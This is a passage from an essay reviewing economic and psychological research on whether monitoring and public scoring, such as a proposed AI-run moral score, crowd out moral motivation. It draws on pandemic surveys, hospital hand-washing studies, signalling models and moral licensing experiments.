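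The version in which the principal had no choice is fairly encouraging for a city-wide score, because a scheme that applies the same rules to everyone does not single anyone out as untrustworthy. Residents may still feel distrusted by the officials who adopted it. Whether they would take offence at a machine in the same way is a separate question.

### Voluntary and compulsory rules in the pandemic

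Schmelz (2020) took the question from the laboratory to government policy in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*. Schmelz surveyed 4,799 people in Germany in spring 2020 about contact-tracing apps, vaccination, masks, and limits on travel and on meeting others. Respondents said how far they agreed to follow each measure if the government strongly recommended it, and if the government made it compulsory and checked compliance.

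Compulsion did not raise average agreement with any of the five measures. It reduced agreement most for the contact-tracing app, which 36 percent of people fully agreed to use if it was voluntary and 18 percent if it was compulsory. The share who did not agree at all rose from 22 to 41 percent. For masks and travel, the people who disliked compulsion and those who preferred it offset each other. Only 7 percent agreed less under compulsion on all five measures.

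Control aversion was stronger among people who distrusted the government. It was also stronger among those who trusted other people, perhaps because those who expect their neighbours to behave well see less need for enforcement and are more insulted by it. People who had grown up in East Germany, especially the older ones, minded compulsion less, which Schmelz interprets as a lasting effect of life under a coercive state. If she is right, people in different countries could react very differently to the same score.

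Schmelz asked about agreement rather than compliance, because people may obey a law for any reason. This was a sensible way to study motives, but the answers also reflect opinions about policy. Someone can be willing to get vaccinated for the sake of others and still not agree to a law that requires it of everyone. Respondents also gave up nothing by objecting, and the students in Jena and Trento objected to control most under that condition. Schmelz did find that the share of people who fully agreed to use a voluntary app almost matched the share who later installed it, which was 37 percent of those with a suitable phone. No such check exists for the answers about compulsion.

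Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, surveyed 2,653 of these people again in the autumn. Infections had risen fifteenfold since spring, but full support for compulsory vaccination had dropped from 44 to 28 percent, while support for voluntary vaccination had hardly moved. More altruistic respondents were more likely to support vaccination when it was voluntary, but not when it was compulsory, which is the pattern crowding out would produce. But vaccination was still voluntary and the government had not changed its position, so the survey shows growing dislike of a hypothetical policy rather than a reaction to actual enforcement.

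Schmelz and Bowles add a harm from enforcement that the laboratory games leave out. In their model, people become more willing to get vaccinated as they see others do it, since each vaccinated neighbour is a sign that the vaccine is safe and that people are doing their part. Under compulsion, a vaccinated neighbour may have had no choice, so the example is less persuasive. Points could weaken good examples in a similar way. But the model assumes this effect, and the survey did not test it.

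### When penalties strengthen motives

Schmelz summarises three main sources of crowding out that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes discuss. An incentive can reveal what whoever set it thinks of people. It can make a moral choice look like one in which ethics has no place. It can also leave people feeling that their actions are no longer their own. Each source suggests a condition for crowding in. A penalty is more likely to strengthen moral motivation if it comes from someone people trust, reminds them what they owe each other, and leaves them some freedom to choose.

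Schmelz describes how a penalty can protect people's willingness to do their share. In laboratory games where players contribute to a common fund, many start out generous but give less over time as they become discouraged or angry at those who contribute nothing. Punishing the free riders prevents this decline, and the willing players can keep contributing without feeling exploited. Schmelz thinks compulsory masks had a good chance of working for similar reasons. People could see who was wearing one, and the duty came up every day, whereas use of a contact-tracing app was much harder to observe.

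Lax enforcement can also reduce trust in a government. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* accepts that mandates may damage trust, especially when a government had promised not to impose them. But it also argues that governments may need tougher measures to keep the trust of the large majority who are already vaccinated. An operator of a moral score would likewise face people who object to enforcement and people who want it. Residents who already behave well may welcome a penalty for their neighbours but resent being monitored themselves.

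### Badges on hospital wards

None of this shows what happens when people work under monitoring for years, but hospitals offer some evidence. Caregivers know that clean hands protect their patients, yet they typically clean them on fewer than half of the occasions when they should. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied hospitals that had started tracking hand-washing with radio badges. The system recorded when a caregiver entered a patient's room and whether anyone used the soap or sanitiser dispenser there. Managers received each caregiver's compliance rate and could discuss it with that person or share the results with staff, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016).

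That compliance rate nearly fits the definition of an AI-run moral score, since software calculated it for each person from a record of conduct that protects others. But it covered only one professional duty, and the software counted events without having to judge whether an act was good.

The study covered 71 units in 42 hospitals, with over 20 million occasions for hand-washing in three and a half years. The units switched on their systems at different times, which allowed Staats and colleagues to separate the effect of monitoring from general trends and public campaigns. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, average dispenser use rose from 28.4 times per bed per day before monitoring to 46 at the launch, while staff without badges did not change their habits. Use kept rising until the twentieth month and then slowly declined. After three years it was back to its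 level in the first month, still far above the level before monitoring. The researchers calculated that at that rate of decline, the gains would take about ten years to disappear.

Results varied widely around these averages. RFID Journal reports that hand-washing increased in 55 of the 71 units. Units with stronger hand-washing norms before the launch gained more. If monitoring had been replacing people's own motives from the start, those units might have gained less. Their larger gains look more like crowding in, though units with good habits may also have had better managers, who made better use of the data.

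In nine units, individual monitoring ended during the study, but the dispensers kept counting uses. Hand-washing fell below its level before the badges were introduced, though it is unclear how far. UCLA Anderson Review reports a drop of about a fifth, from 35 uses per bed per day before monitoring to 28.4 after it ended. But it also gives 28.4 as the figure for all 71 units before the launch, so one of the two may be a mistake. RFID Journal reports a much smaller drop, from a compliance rate of about 46 percent before monitoring to 44 percent after, and counts 12 units that stopped, in nine hospitals.

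Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, suggests in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that the badges may have crowded out caregivers' own sense of duty. Caregivers may have started washing their hands because of the badges instead, and so had neither reason once the badges were gone. She adds that the team had no data on the psychology behind the drop.

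### Why hand-washing fell so low

Hospitals chose when to stop monitoring, typically after about a year, when the budget ran out. A shortage of money could have reduced hand-washing in other ways, for example by leaving fewer nurses with more to do. Staff may also have concluded that management no longer cared about clean hands, a possibility raised by Bradley Staats, the study's lead author. That would be a loss of motivation, but it would come from how staff interpreted the end of monitoring rather than from the monitoring itself.

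Other measures may also have ended along with the badges. Proventix, the company that made the system, recommends that hospitals combine it with feedback, goals, competition, leadership and incentives. The researchers analysed the company's records but did not visit the hospitals or study how managers used the data. If a unit dropped its goals and feedback when it dropped the badges, nobody can tell which change affected caregivers' behaviour. Caregivers may also have cared about patients as much as before and simply forgotten more often without prompts.

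Chance could account for some of the fall. The units that stopped had started out better than average, with 35 uses per bed against 28.4 for all units, or 46 percent compliance against about 40. These starting levels came from a few weeks before the launch. A unit measured at an unusually good moment will probably do worse the next time, like the most generous givers in Senegal. Preparations for the new system might also have made people more careful than usual just before it began.

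Another difficulty is how the researchers measured hand washing. The badges recorded how often caregivers entered patients' rooms, and so how often they should have washed their hands. Without badges, the researchers could count only how often people used the dispensers. A ward with fewer staff visits per bed would therefore look less hygienic even if everyone washed their hands as reliably as before. The unit totals also could not distinguish nurses becoming less careful from careful nurses being replaced by less careful ones.

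None of these explanations rules out crowding out, and several may have worked together. To separate them, researchers would need to end monitoring in randomly chosen units, keep the managers' messages the same, follow individual caregivers, and ask about their reasons before, during and after monitoring. The study gives strong evidence that a year or more of monitoring did not create a lasting habit, but much weaker evidence that it destroyed an earlier motive.

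### After other monitors left

GitHub's removal of its activity streaks was a similar test online, but other hospitals are a closer comparison. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues used dispensers that counted every use to track how often staff on two transplant wards washed their hands around human auditors. In the room nearest the auditor, hand-washing rose from about four times an hour to nearly ten, but the effect did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. Such brief visits probably don't strengthen or weaken anyone's motives much, but the change in hand-washing shows how much of this conduct depended on the observer.

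In a longer comparison at an intensive care unit in southern Israel, Livshiz-Riven, Azulay and colleagues (2022), in *The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance*, measured compliance by closed-circuit television before and after a period in which nurses openly observed their colleagues and corrected them on the spot. Compliance was 41.5 percent before and 42 percent after. During open observation it was about 64 percent, whether or not the observer gave feedback. The staff knew they might be watched on camera, but evidently paid less attention to the cameras than to a colleague standing nearby.

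The total stayed the same because some habits improved as others got worse. Hand-washing before sterile procedures, which the nurses had stressed, rose from 13 to 52 percent, while hand-washing before ordinary contact with patients fell from 55 to 33 percent. The feedback may have taught staff which occasions mattered to the people checking them, leading to lasting gains on those occasions and losses on others. However, some of these percentages come from only a few dozen observations, and the second round of filming overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted the unit's routines.

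PICNet's *Accelerating Hand Hygiene Together* (2023), a presentation by a Canadian infection control network, describes a follow-up study in which compliance fell from 58 percent during an intervention to 46 percent later and 34 percent during the pandemic. Gains were lost, but without a figure from before the intervention, we cannot tell whether compliance fell below its original level. In such programmes, compliance usually seems to return to where it started. *How a smiley protects health* notes that this often happens after one-off training.

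The hospital units in Staats's study are therefore unusual because they ended up worse than they began. Their staff had been monitored individually for much longer than people who met an occasional auditor, so longer monitoring may do more damage, but the budget cuts and counting problems could equally explain the difference. Withdrawing monitoring repeatedly would help to show which explanation is right. Pong, Fernie and Holliday (2019) tried something similar in *Effect of intermittent deployment of an electronic monitoring system*, installing a system in a Toronto rehabilitation unit three times, six months apart. *Can electronic monitoring systems improve hand hygiene?*, from Becker's ASC, reports that dispenser use rose when the system was in place and declined as it stayed on, but that the decline ended when a new period began. If each round had reduced the staff's own motivation, one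 might expect them to respond less each time.

One experiment did find that a gain outlasted the feedback that produced it. *Evaluating automatic hand hygiene monitoring systems* describes how Storey and colleagues gave staff on three wards badges that turned from green to amber to red if the wearer failed to clean their hands. Compliance tripled to 66.5 percent and held up in the next phase, when the colours were off. The researchers later tried tables and graphs of past performance, but compliance still declined. A coloured badge reminds staff when they need to clean their hands, which may help them form a habit. But the system kept recording while the colours were off, so the experiment does not show what staff would have done without monitoring.

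## Acting before an audience: how a visible score changes what good deeds signal

In the hospitals, mainly managers and colleagues saw the hand-washing records, but in the Rongcheng village of Jiakuang Majia, any neighbour could read the stars on the notice board. A public score gives people another reason to behave well, because their conduct affects their reputation. It can also change what neighbours think of a good deed, since they know the person who did it had something to gain. Economists have studied both effects in models that hold everyone's moral motivation fixed, which show how much a score could change behaviour without changing that motivation.

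### One good deed in front of the neighbours

Suppose a village asks for volunteers to clear snow. Everyone finds the work equally tiresome, but some people want to help more than others. If nobody will find out who came, only those who most want to help turn up. More people come if the neighbours will find out, because those who help look kinder than those who stay at home.

Let v be the strength of a villager's moral motivation, c the cost of helping, and μ the weight the villager puts on image. Let Δ be the reputation gained by helping, which is the average v of people who help minus the average v of people who don't. A villager helps if

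v − c + μΔ ≥ 0.

Suppose v is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the village and c is 0.7. Neighbours cannot see anyone's v, but they can work out that everyone above some cutoff will help. The average v among helpers is then halfway between the cutoff and 1, and the average among those who stay at home is halfway between 0 and the cutoff. These averages are 1/2 apart wherever the cutoff falls, so Δ is 1/2 and the cutoff is 0.7 − μ/2.

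| | Nobody watching (μ = 0) | Weak image concern (μ = 0.4) | Strong image concern (μ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for helping | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Villagers who help | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Helpers who would have come unseen | 100% | 60% | 43% |
| Average v of helpers | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Average v of those at home | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If a notice board raises μ from 0.4 to 0.8, the share of villagers who help rises from 50 to 70 percent. The 30 percent who would clear snow unseen all still come, but they now make up 43 percent of helpers instead of 60 percent. This is a composition effect rather than crowding out, because every villager has the same v as before. Someone who interviewed the helpers before and after might mistakenly conclude that the board had damaged the village's morals.

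The model also predicts that helping returns to its old level when the board comes down. In the hospital units that gave up their badges, hand-washing seems to have fallen below its level before the badges were introduced. If that drop was real, the loss of an audience cannot fully explain it.

As more people help, the reputations of both helpers and non-helpers fall. The standing of a villager who stays at home throughout drops from 0.25 to 0.15. The village average is always 0.5, so the new helpers gain reputation at other people's expense. Bénabou and Tirole therefore call the pursuit of esteem a zero-sum game. They argue that the ideal reward for a good deed is smaller than its value to others, because people are partly motivated by esteem, which brings no net gain to society.

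### Honour and shame

The gap in reputation, Δ, stays at 1/2 only because v is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that high values of v are more common than low ones, with a density of 2v. With a cutoff of v*, Δ is (2/3)/(1 + v*), which rises from 0.44 to 0.51 as the cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Each new helper makes the few people still at home look worse, which adds to the pressure on them to help.

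Bénabou and Tirole expect this pattern for conduct such as obeying the law, where people mainly want to avoid being taken for one of a few bad people. They expect the opposite for heroic acts such as donating an organ, where a few outstanding people gain honour that fades as others join them. Rewards and penalties should therefore increase ordinary decency more than heroism. If people care enough about shame, the same village could settle into a norm where nearly everyone helps or one where hardly anyone does. In principle, a temporary score could then move the village permanently from one norm to the other, again without changing anyone's moral motivation.

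Staying home is less shameful when some people have a good excuse. Suppose a fifth of villagers cannot come because of illness or work, and nobody can check. With the cutoff at 0.5, the average v of those at home rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The result is the same if the village fails to record a fifth of the good deeds, so a low score should be less damaging when people know the system misses a lot. Better records would remove this protection. Compulsion, by contrast, reduces honour, because neighbours learn less about a helper when they suspect the helper had no choice.

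### Adding a reward

The villagers differ only in how much they want to help, but people also differ in how much they want a reward. Bénabou and Tirole's main result depends on this. In their model, a person chooses how much good to do, a, in order to maximise

(v_a + v_y·y)a − C(a) + μ_a·E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y·E(v_y | a, y).

Here v_a is the value the person puts on doing good, whether from concern for others or from the joy of giving, and v_y is how much they want money or other rewards. The reward for each unit of good is y, and C(a) is the cost in time and trouble. The last two terms concern image. E(v_a | a, y) is observers' estimate of how good the person is, given what the person did and stood to gain, and E(v_y | a, y) is their estimate of how greedy the person is. The weights μ_a and μ_y measure how much the person cares about each impression. Both increase with how many people hear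 about the deed and how long the record lasts.

Observers learn a lot about a person's goodness (v_a) from an unrewarded good deed. A reward makes the deed weaker evidence of goodness, because observers then see only the combined effect of goodness and greed. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect.

Bénabou and Tirole work out how large the effect is when v_a and v_y follow separate bell curves and the cost is ka²/2. Let m be the average of v_y, and let θ be the spread of v_y divided by the spread of v_a. A larger reward then reduces the total amount of good people do whenever

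m/k < μ_a·2yθ²/(1 + y²θ²)² + μ_y·θ²(1 − y²θ²)/(1 + y²θ²)².

The left side is the ordinary attraction of a reward, and the right side is the damage to image. Suppose m, k, θ and the average v_a are all 1, μ_a is 4, and nobody minds looking greedy, so μ_y is 0. With a reward of y, the average amount of good is then 1 + y + 4/(1 + y²). This is 5 with no reward, 4 with a reward of 1, 3.8 with a reward of 2, and 5.2 with a reward of 4. Any reward between about 0.3 and 3.7 produces less good than no reward.

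If people do mind looking greedy, even a tiny reward can backfire. At y = 0 the condition becomes m/k < μ_y·θ², so a slight worry about greed is enough if people differ much more in greed than in goodness. The danger comes at the point where a good deed stops being a sacrifice and becomes profitable. For people with other uses for their time, Bénabou and Tirole place that point at the value of the time rather than at zero. A reward that looks substantial may therefore be small once the value of the time is subtracted.

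The reward attracts greedier people and may drive away some of the more public-spirited, who now get less credit. Zurich's reliable blood donors did not leave, but few other people would have known about their offers to donate. The same equations can describe self-image. People remember their actions better than their motives, so someone looking back on a rewarded good deed may doubt why they did it.

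Bénabou and Tirole call all this crowding out, but in their model the reward weakens image motivation and leaves moral motivation, v_a, unchanged. So even a large fall in good deeds after a town introduces rewards would not show that its residents had become less moral.

Publicity has a similar weakness. Some people care about their image much more than others do, so observers may suspect that a public good deed comes from vanity. In the model, once publicity is high, its benefit grows only with the cube root of visibility, so an audience eight times as large would have only twice the effect.

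### Do observers discount public good deeds?

The theory assumes that people think less of a good deed when the person who did it had something else to gain. In *Virtue Discounting*, Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2023) tested this with reputation as the gain, in 14 online experiments with 9,360 participants. They described a woman who had done several generous or impartial things, in public or in private, and asked participants to rate her from 0 to 100. Participants rated her 72 on average when she had acted in public and 82 when she had acted in private.

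Some of this gap comes from the wording. In several experiments, the researchers told participants that the woman was especially generous when others were watching, which practically gave them the answer. But in later experiments participants learned only whether other people knew what she had done, and the general pattern held. In two of these, Kraft-Todd and colleagues added a version that did not mention an audience. Participants rated publicly generous women about six points lower than women in that version, and privately generous women about the same. People seem to mark down public generosity rather than give extra credit for private generosity.

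The drop from private to public was larger for generosity (84 to 71) than for impartiality (80 to 73). Perhaps people think someone who treats everyone equally is following a rule, and so are less likely to suspect them of showing off. If the same pattern held for a moral score, making credit public would reduce its value more for a donation than for fair dealing.

Participants thought the women who acted in public had weaker principles and cared more about reputation. In a statistical breakdown, the loss of perceived principle accounted for 87 percent of the discount and suspected reputation-seeking for 13 percent. Because participants gave these ratings together, the breakdown can only suggest causes. Still, public good deeds kept most of their credit, with average ratings well above the middle of the scale. The experiments measured what people infer about strangers from short descriptions,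 not how people behave when their neighbours judge them this way.

### Paying people in public and in private

An experiment called Click for Charity tested whether payment weakens the effect of an audience. Each of 161 Princeton undergraduates had five minutes to press two keys alternately. Every pair of presses earned money for a charity, starting at one cent and falling as the total grew. Some students also earned the same amount for themselves. Some worked in private, while others knew they would have to tell the room afterwards how much they had raised and how much they had earned. The table shows the average number of pairs among students working for the American Red Cross, which most of the campus approved of.

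| | No payment to the student | Payment to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 517 | 737 |
| Public | 900 | 814 |

An audience added 383 pairs when students were unpaid but only 77 when they were paid. Payment clearly increased effort in private, while in public paid students did slightly less than unpaid ones, a difference that chance could explain. The result fits the theory that payment weakens image motivation, but it does not show a net decline in effort, which the theory also allows. Paid students with an audience still did much more than unpaid students without one.

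To test whether the students in public were already pressing as fast as they could, the researchers offered 26 other students large bonuses for speed. Those students averaged 1,290 pairs, so most students in the main experiment could have done more. Other students worked for the National Rifle Association, which most of the campus disliked. An audience did not increase their unpaid effort, so the students who worked for the Red Cross in public were probably not just showing off how fast they could press keys.

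The experiment had only about 20 students for each combination of charity, payment and audience. When the researchers analyzed both charities together, the evidence that payment worked less well in public was fairly strong if they went by each student's view of campus opinion, but only borderline (p = 0.06) if they went by the charity itself. In a follow-up at an MIT gym, 151 people cycled for charity. Payment added about half a mile in private and nothing in public, but the researchers paid only those who came in the later weeks, so the paid and unpaid groups may have differed in other ways. Similarly, in records of volunteer firefighters, small stipends did less to increase volunteering among those who cared more about their reputation.

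These studies measured effort but did not measure motives. None of the volunteers had a score or a lasting public record, and the Princeton audience was a room of fellow students who heard the results once.

### How much difference an audience makes

*Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 results from 117 papers, covering 788,164 people. On average, being observed increased good conduct, with a correlation of 0.14. This is roughly equivalent to 57 percent of people acting well when observed and 43 percent when unobserved. In studies outside the laboratory, the correlation was only 0.08.

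The average combines very different situations. In some studies a person stood behind the participants and watched, while in others the participants saw only a picture of eyes. The effect was larger when participants made repeated decisions (0.27, against 0.11 for single ones) and when their conduct could affect how others treated them later in the experiment (0.25, against 0.12). When Bradley and colleagues tested the important features together, only repetition still made a clear difference. A moral score involves repeated conduct and consequences, which should strengthen its effect, but effects are smaller outside the laboratory, where such a score operates. About 80 percent of the studies came from Western, industrialised countries, so the average may not be a good guide to the effect in a Chinese city.

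Bolton, Dimant and Schmidt (2019), in *When a Nudge Backfires*, separated the effect of being watched from the effect of benefiting from a good reputation. In a laboratory in Kiel, students with €10 could give any part of it to a charity, which also had €10, or take any part of the charity's money. Some students had no observer, some had one who could only watch, and some had one who could reward them afterwards from a separate fund. On average, the charity gained 11 percent when nobody watched, 2 percent when the observer could only watch, and 41 percent when the observer could give a reward.

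The difference between 11 and 2 percent could easily be chance, so Bolton and colleagues repeated those two versions online with 447 people and smaller stakes. This time the charity lost money in both, 18 percent without an observer and 28 percent with one, and the difference was less likely to be chance (p = 0.04). The researchers think the givers compared their own money with the observer's and became less willing to fall behind someone who was watching. In another version, participants first guessed what other people had done, which seemed to counteract the harm by drawing attention to the social norm.

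These results seem to conflict with those of Bradley and colleagues, who found the strongest effect (0.35) when observers did nothing but watch. But that figure comes from only 12 studies, and in some of them an observer stood right behind the participant, whereas the observers in Kiel and online never learned who the giver was. In the 2020 version of their paper, Bolton, Dimant and Schmidt limit their conclusion to anonymous settings like theirs. If nobody can connect a deed with a person, the deed can do little for that person's reputation, and μ should be close to zero. The experiments are therefore better evidence about anonymous monitoring than about a notice board with names on it.

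The large increase in giving when observers could give rewards is also weak evidence of moral motivation. Students who expected more money back gave more, so some of them probably gave as an investment. A city that linked its scores to valuable benefits might see a similar rise in good deeds and learn almost nothing about why residents did them.

### When everyone knows that the score brings rewards

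Neighbours in Jiakuang Majia knew that high scorers received rice and cooking oil, so publicity probably encouraged good conduct less than it would have if the stars had brought no reward. In Click for Charity, the closest test, an audience had about a fifth as much effect on students who were paid as on those who were not.

How much a reward weakens the signal should depend on the reward. Bénabou and Tirole note that charities often thank donors with mugs and umbrellas, which are cheap and worth about the same to everyone, so few people would suspect a donor of giving to get one. Rice and oil are fairly similar. Medical treatment before payment, however, may be worth a great deal to someone ill and short of money and almost nothing to a healthy neighbour. Neighbours should therefore learn less about a person's character from a good score that brings such a benefit. Nobody seems to have tested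 this prediction with a moral score.

An operator might try to avoid the problem by keeping the rewards quiet. In an earlier version of their paper, Bénabou and Tirole discuss organisations that announce small rewards in public and then find it profitable to offer larger ones in private. People who expect this will discount the announcement. Keeping rewards quiet would be even harder for a city, since residents won't change their behaviour for benefits they don't know about.

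A total score also weakens the signal by hiding which acts produced it. Neighbours who see only the star rating cannot tell whether it reflects kindness, wealth or luck, though in a small village they may already know.

A person's existing record also affects how much one more good deed can add to their reputation. Suppose the neighbours know from a reliable score that someone's v lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Helping to clear snow can now add only 0.1 to that person's reputation instead of 0.5. With μ at 0.8, the cutoff for people in this range rises from 0.3 to 0.62, so more than half of them stay at home, though all would have helped in front of strangers.

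Experiments reported in *Incentives for Prosocial Behavior* support this idea. People who had volunteered before were less likely to volunteer again if their history was public. They were also less likely to be put off by a public payment, apparently because they no longer had to prove that they weren't greedy. A good score could therefore make people less concerned about their image and less wary of rewards. The effect would be weaker if the score fell soon after people stopped earning points, since they would have to keep doing good deeds to maintain it.

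Low scores may remain more effective than high ones. Stopping at a red light earns little honour, whether or not points are at stake. Under the theory of honour and shame, a public score should be better at enforcing common rules than at inspiring unusual generosity, particularly where most people already follow the rules.

These predictions all concern image, so a city's records could confirm them all without showing whether moral motivation had changed. In the snow-clearing model, 30 percent of villagers would help unseen, with or without a notice board. That share should stay the same if the score only changes who sees good deeds, but fall if the score crowds out moral motivation.

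## Conduct the score does not see

Researchers could look for that fall in unscored conduct, such as how people treat their friends and colleagues. If people became less helpful to them after a city launched a score, crowding out would be an obvious explanation. But friends and colleagues are an audience too, and they may know the person's score. *Moral Licensing* (Hong, Tirole and Zhang, 2026) presents a model in which private conduct gets worse although everyone's moral motivation stays the same. An earlier version (Hong, Tirole and Zhang, 2024) begins with AI, ratings and facial recognition, which let more people see behaviour that used to be private.

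### Good in public, selfish in private

The model extends the snow-clearing example from one act to many. A fraction t of each person's acts is public. Everyone sees these, but only the people on the receiving end see the private acts as well. Each person behaves the same way in all public acts and the same way in all private ones, and cares equally about every onlooker's opinion.

Suppose half of all acts are public and the weight on image is 0.4. As before, moral motivation v is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and helping costs 0.7. People with v above 0.58 help in both public and private, those between 0.38 and 0.58 help only in public, and those below 0.38 never help. If every act were private, the cutoff for helping would be 0.5.

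For example, a woman whose v is 0.45 loses 0.25 by helping, before any gain in reputation. In the all-private case, a good deed would raise her reputation by 0.5, which is worth only 0.2 to her, so she would not help. When half of her acts are public, each good deed in public also improves her standing with someone who deals with her privately. That person would otherwise take her for someone who never helps, a group whose average v is 0.19, but now places her in the middle group, whose average is 0.48. This raises the deed's image value to about 0.32, which is more than she loses by helping, so she helps. Hong and colleagues call this cheap signalling.

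Her neighbour has a v of 0.55, so apart from image, helping is a net loss to him of only 0.15. In the all-private case he would help, because he would lose 0.2 in image by refusing. But once he has a record of public good deeds, someone he refuses in private still thinks his v is about 0.48. Helping would raise that estimate to 0.79, but the difference is worth only 0.12 to him, so he refuses. This is moral licensing, or behaving worse in one matter after showing oneself good in another.

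In general, let M(a, b) be the average v of people between a and b. The cutoffs for helping in public and in private satisfy

v_pub − c + μ[Δ(v_pub) + ((1 − t)/t)·(M(v_pub, v_priv) − M(0, v_pub))] = 0

v_priv − c + μ[Δ(v_priv) − (M(v_pub, v_priv) − M(0, v_priv))] = 0.

Without the last term inside each square bracket, both equations would be the condition for a single act. That term is the additional credit for public good deeds in the first equation and the licence in the second. In the example, the equations reduce to v_pub = 0.5 − 0.2·v_priv·(1 − t)/t and v_priv = 0.5 + 0.2·v_pub, which give the following results.

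| Share of acts that are public | People who help in public | People who help in private | Share of all acts that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 50% |
| One sixth | 100% | 50% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 48% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 42% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 41% | 50.5% |
| All | 50% | – | 50% |

When few acts are public, a little public virtue protects a person's standing in many private relationships. While no more than one sixth of acts are public, everyone can manage this, so it sets nobody apart and gives nobody a licence to be selfish in private. As more acts become public, the same protection requires more good deeds and covers fewer relationships, so some people give up on it. Those who continue look better by comparison, which gives them a stronger licence. Conduct therefore gets worse both in public and in private. Total good conduct falls more slowly because acts are moving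 from private to public, where people behave better.

In this example the total never drops below 50 percent, so some publicity is at least as good as none. But an operator who kept extending camera coverage would lose most of the early gain. An operator who counted only recorded acts would also overestimate good conduct. With half of all acts public, the record would show 62 percent good conduct, but the true figure would be 52 percent.

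The drop in private helping from 50 to 41 percent comes entirely from people who had helped partly for their image. A researcher who surveyed friends and colleagues would find real harm, but that harm would not be the crowding out of moral motivation.

In the model, when half of all acts are public, a reward that cuts the cost of public good deeds from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the share of people helping in public from 62 to 81 percent. Helping in public then sets people apart less and the licence weakens, so the share helping in private also rises, from 42 to 46 percent. This runs against the usual worry that rewarding scored conduct harms unscored conduct. But the calculation assumes that everyone values the reward equally, which removes the suspicion of greed that Bénabou and Tirole emphasise.

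Hong and colleagues describe two conditions that weaken licensing. If people think badly enough of someone who is kind only in public, the gap between public and private conduct disappears. People may also care less about whether someone is a good person than about whether that person likes them in particular. A wife, for example, is unlikely to excuse her husband's neglect because he has five stars on the notice board. A score might therefore do less damage in close relationships than among acquaintances, who have less other information about each other.

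### The experiment in Wuhan

To test the model, Hong and colleagues recruited 179 students at Wuhan University in October 2022. Each donor had 100 yuan and could give lunch to up to five street cleaners, spending 20 yuan on each lunch, which was worth 30. Five students acted as observers. Donors made their decisions for six situations, in which the number of public decisions ranged from zero to five. All the observers saw the public decisions, but only some saw the private ones. The computer then picked one situation at random, and each observer rated the donor's generosity from 0 to 5. Each point earned the donor 5 yuan in high-stakes sessions and 3 in low-stakes ones.

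Whenever a situation had both kinds of recipient, students gave more often in public than in private. Across the whole sample, they also gave less often in both settings as the public group grew. Of the 1,024 ways to answer the ten questions, only ten fit the model, yet 134 students (75 percent) gave one of those ten. Of these students, 51 are easy to explain without the model because they either always gave or never gave. The other 83 changed their decisions in the predicted order, still far more than chance would produce.

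Total giving fits the model less well. If motives are evenly spread, the model predicts the most giving when some recipients are public and some private. As predicted, the low-stakes group gave more in total with one public recipient than with none or five. But the high-stakes group gave less with two public recipients than when none or all were public. Evenly spread motives cannot produce this dip, although other distributions might.

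The starting levels may explain this. When everything was private, 78 percent of the high-stakes group gave, compared with only 31 percent of the low-stakes group. The high-stakes group therefore had little room to give more in public but a lot of room to give less in private. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a score that makes some conduct public could do more harm in a community where people already behave well. This is a guess based on two groups of students, one with only 71 people.

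A bigger limitation is that the experiment used money in place of image. Donors and observers never learned one another's identities, so a good rating earned donors cash but no esteem from anyone they knew. With high stakes, full marks from every observer were worth 125 yuan, more than the 100 yuan it cost to help everyone. Hong and colleagues had a good reason to use money, because six payments are worth exactly twice as much as three, while nobody knows whether six onlookers are twice as embarrassing as three. This let them test cleanly whether people understand how a reputation in one setting affects the value of good deeds in another. The experiment could not show whether people treat their friends this way, and it measured only behaviour. The raters were human, though a rating that software turns into a payment is close to a moral score.

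### Does a good record license bad behaviour?

In a 2001 experiment on moral licensing, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. Most researchers explained such results by self-image, arguing that people who have just done a good deed feel like good people and so feel freer to behave badly. If that is right, a high score could make people behave worse even when they are alone, because it would give them official proof of their virtue.

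*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken and colleagues, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But published studies had larger effects than unpublished ones, a sign that failed experiments were less likely to be published. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, published earlier by the same group, repeated an experiment in which writing about one's own good traits had reduced donations to charity. None of the three attempts, including one with 940 people, confirmed the result.

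Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) reported a broader check in *Moral Licensing*, a presentation that shares its main title with the Wuhan paper. They drew studies at random from the literature instead of choosing famous experiments, and had doctoral students repeat them online with two and a half times as many participants as the originals. The table shows the outcomes for 25 findings.

| Outcome | Original studies | Replications |
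|---|---|---|
| Behaved worse after a good deed (licensing) | 73% | 8% |
| Behaved better after a good deed (consistency) | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

One of the two replications in the licensing row was only marginally significant. Donnelly and colleagues calculated that the typical original study had only a 59 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported. Nearly three quarters of the findings in the literature are positive, more than that chance would predict, so the literature probably leaves out many failures. Many of the good deeds were very slight, such as imagining some volunteer work, and we may learn little from them about someone who has earned points for years.

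One objection is that online participants are usually alone. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) examined this by grouping 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants in total, by whether anyone was watching. After they corrected for missing null results, licensing was fairly large when participants were observed (0.51 standard deviations) and absent when they were not (−0.01). The data were about nine times as likely under licensing as under no effect when participants were observed, and about nine times as likely under no effect as under licensing when they were not. Amanda Rotella had an interest in explaining the failures, since she and Pat Barclay had failed to reproduce licensing online.

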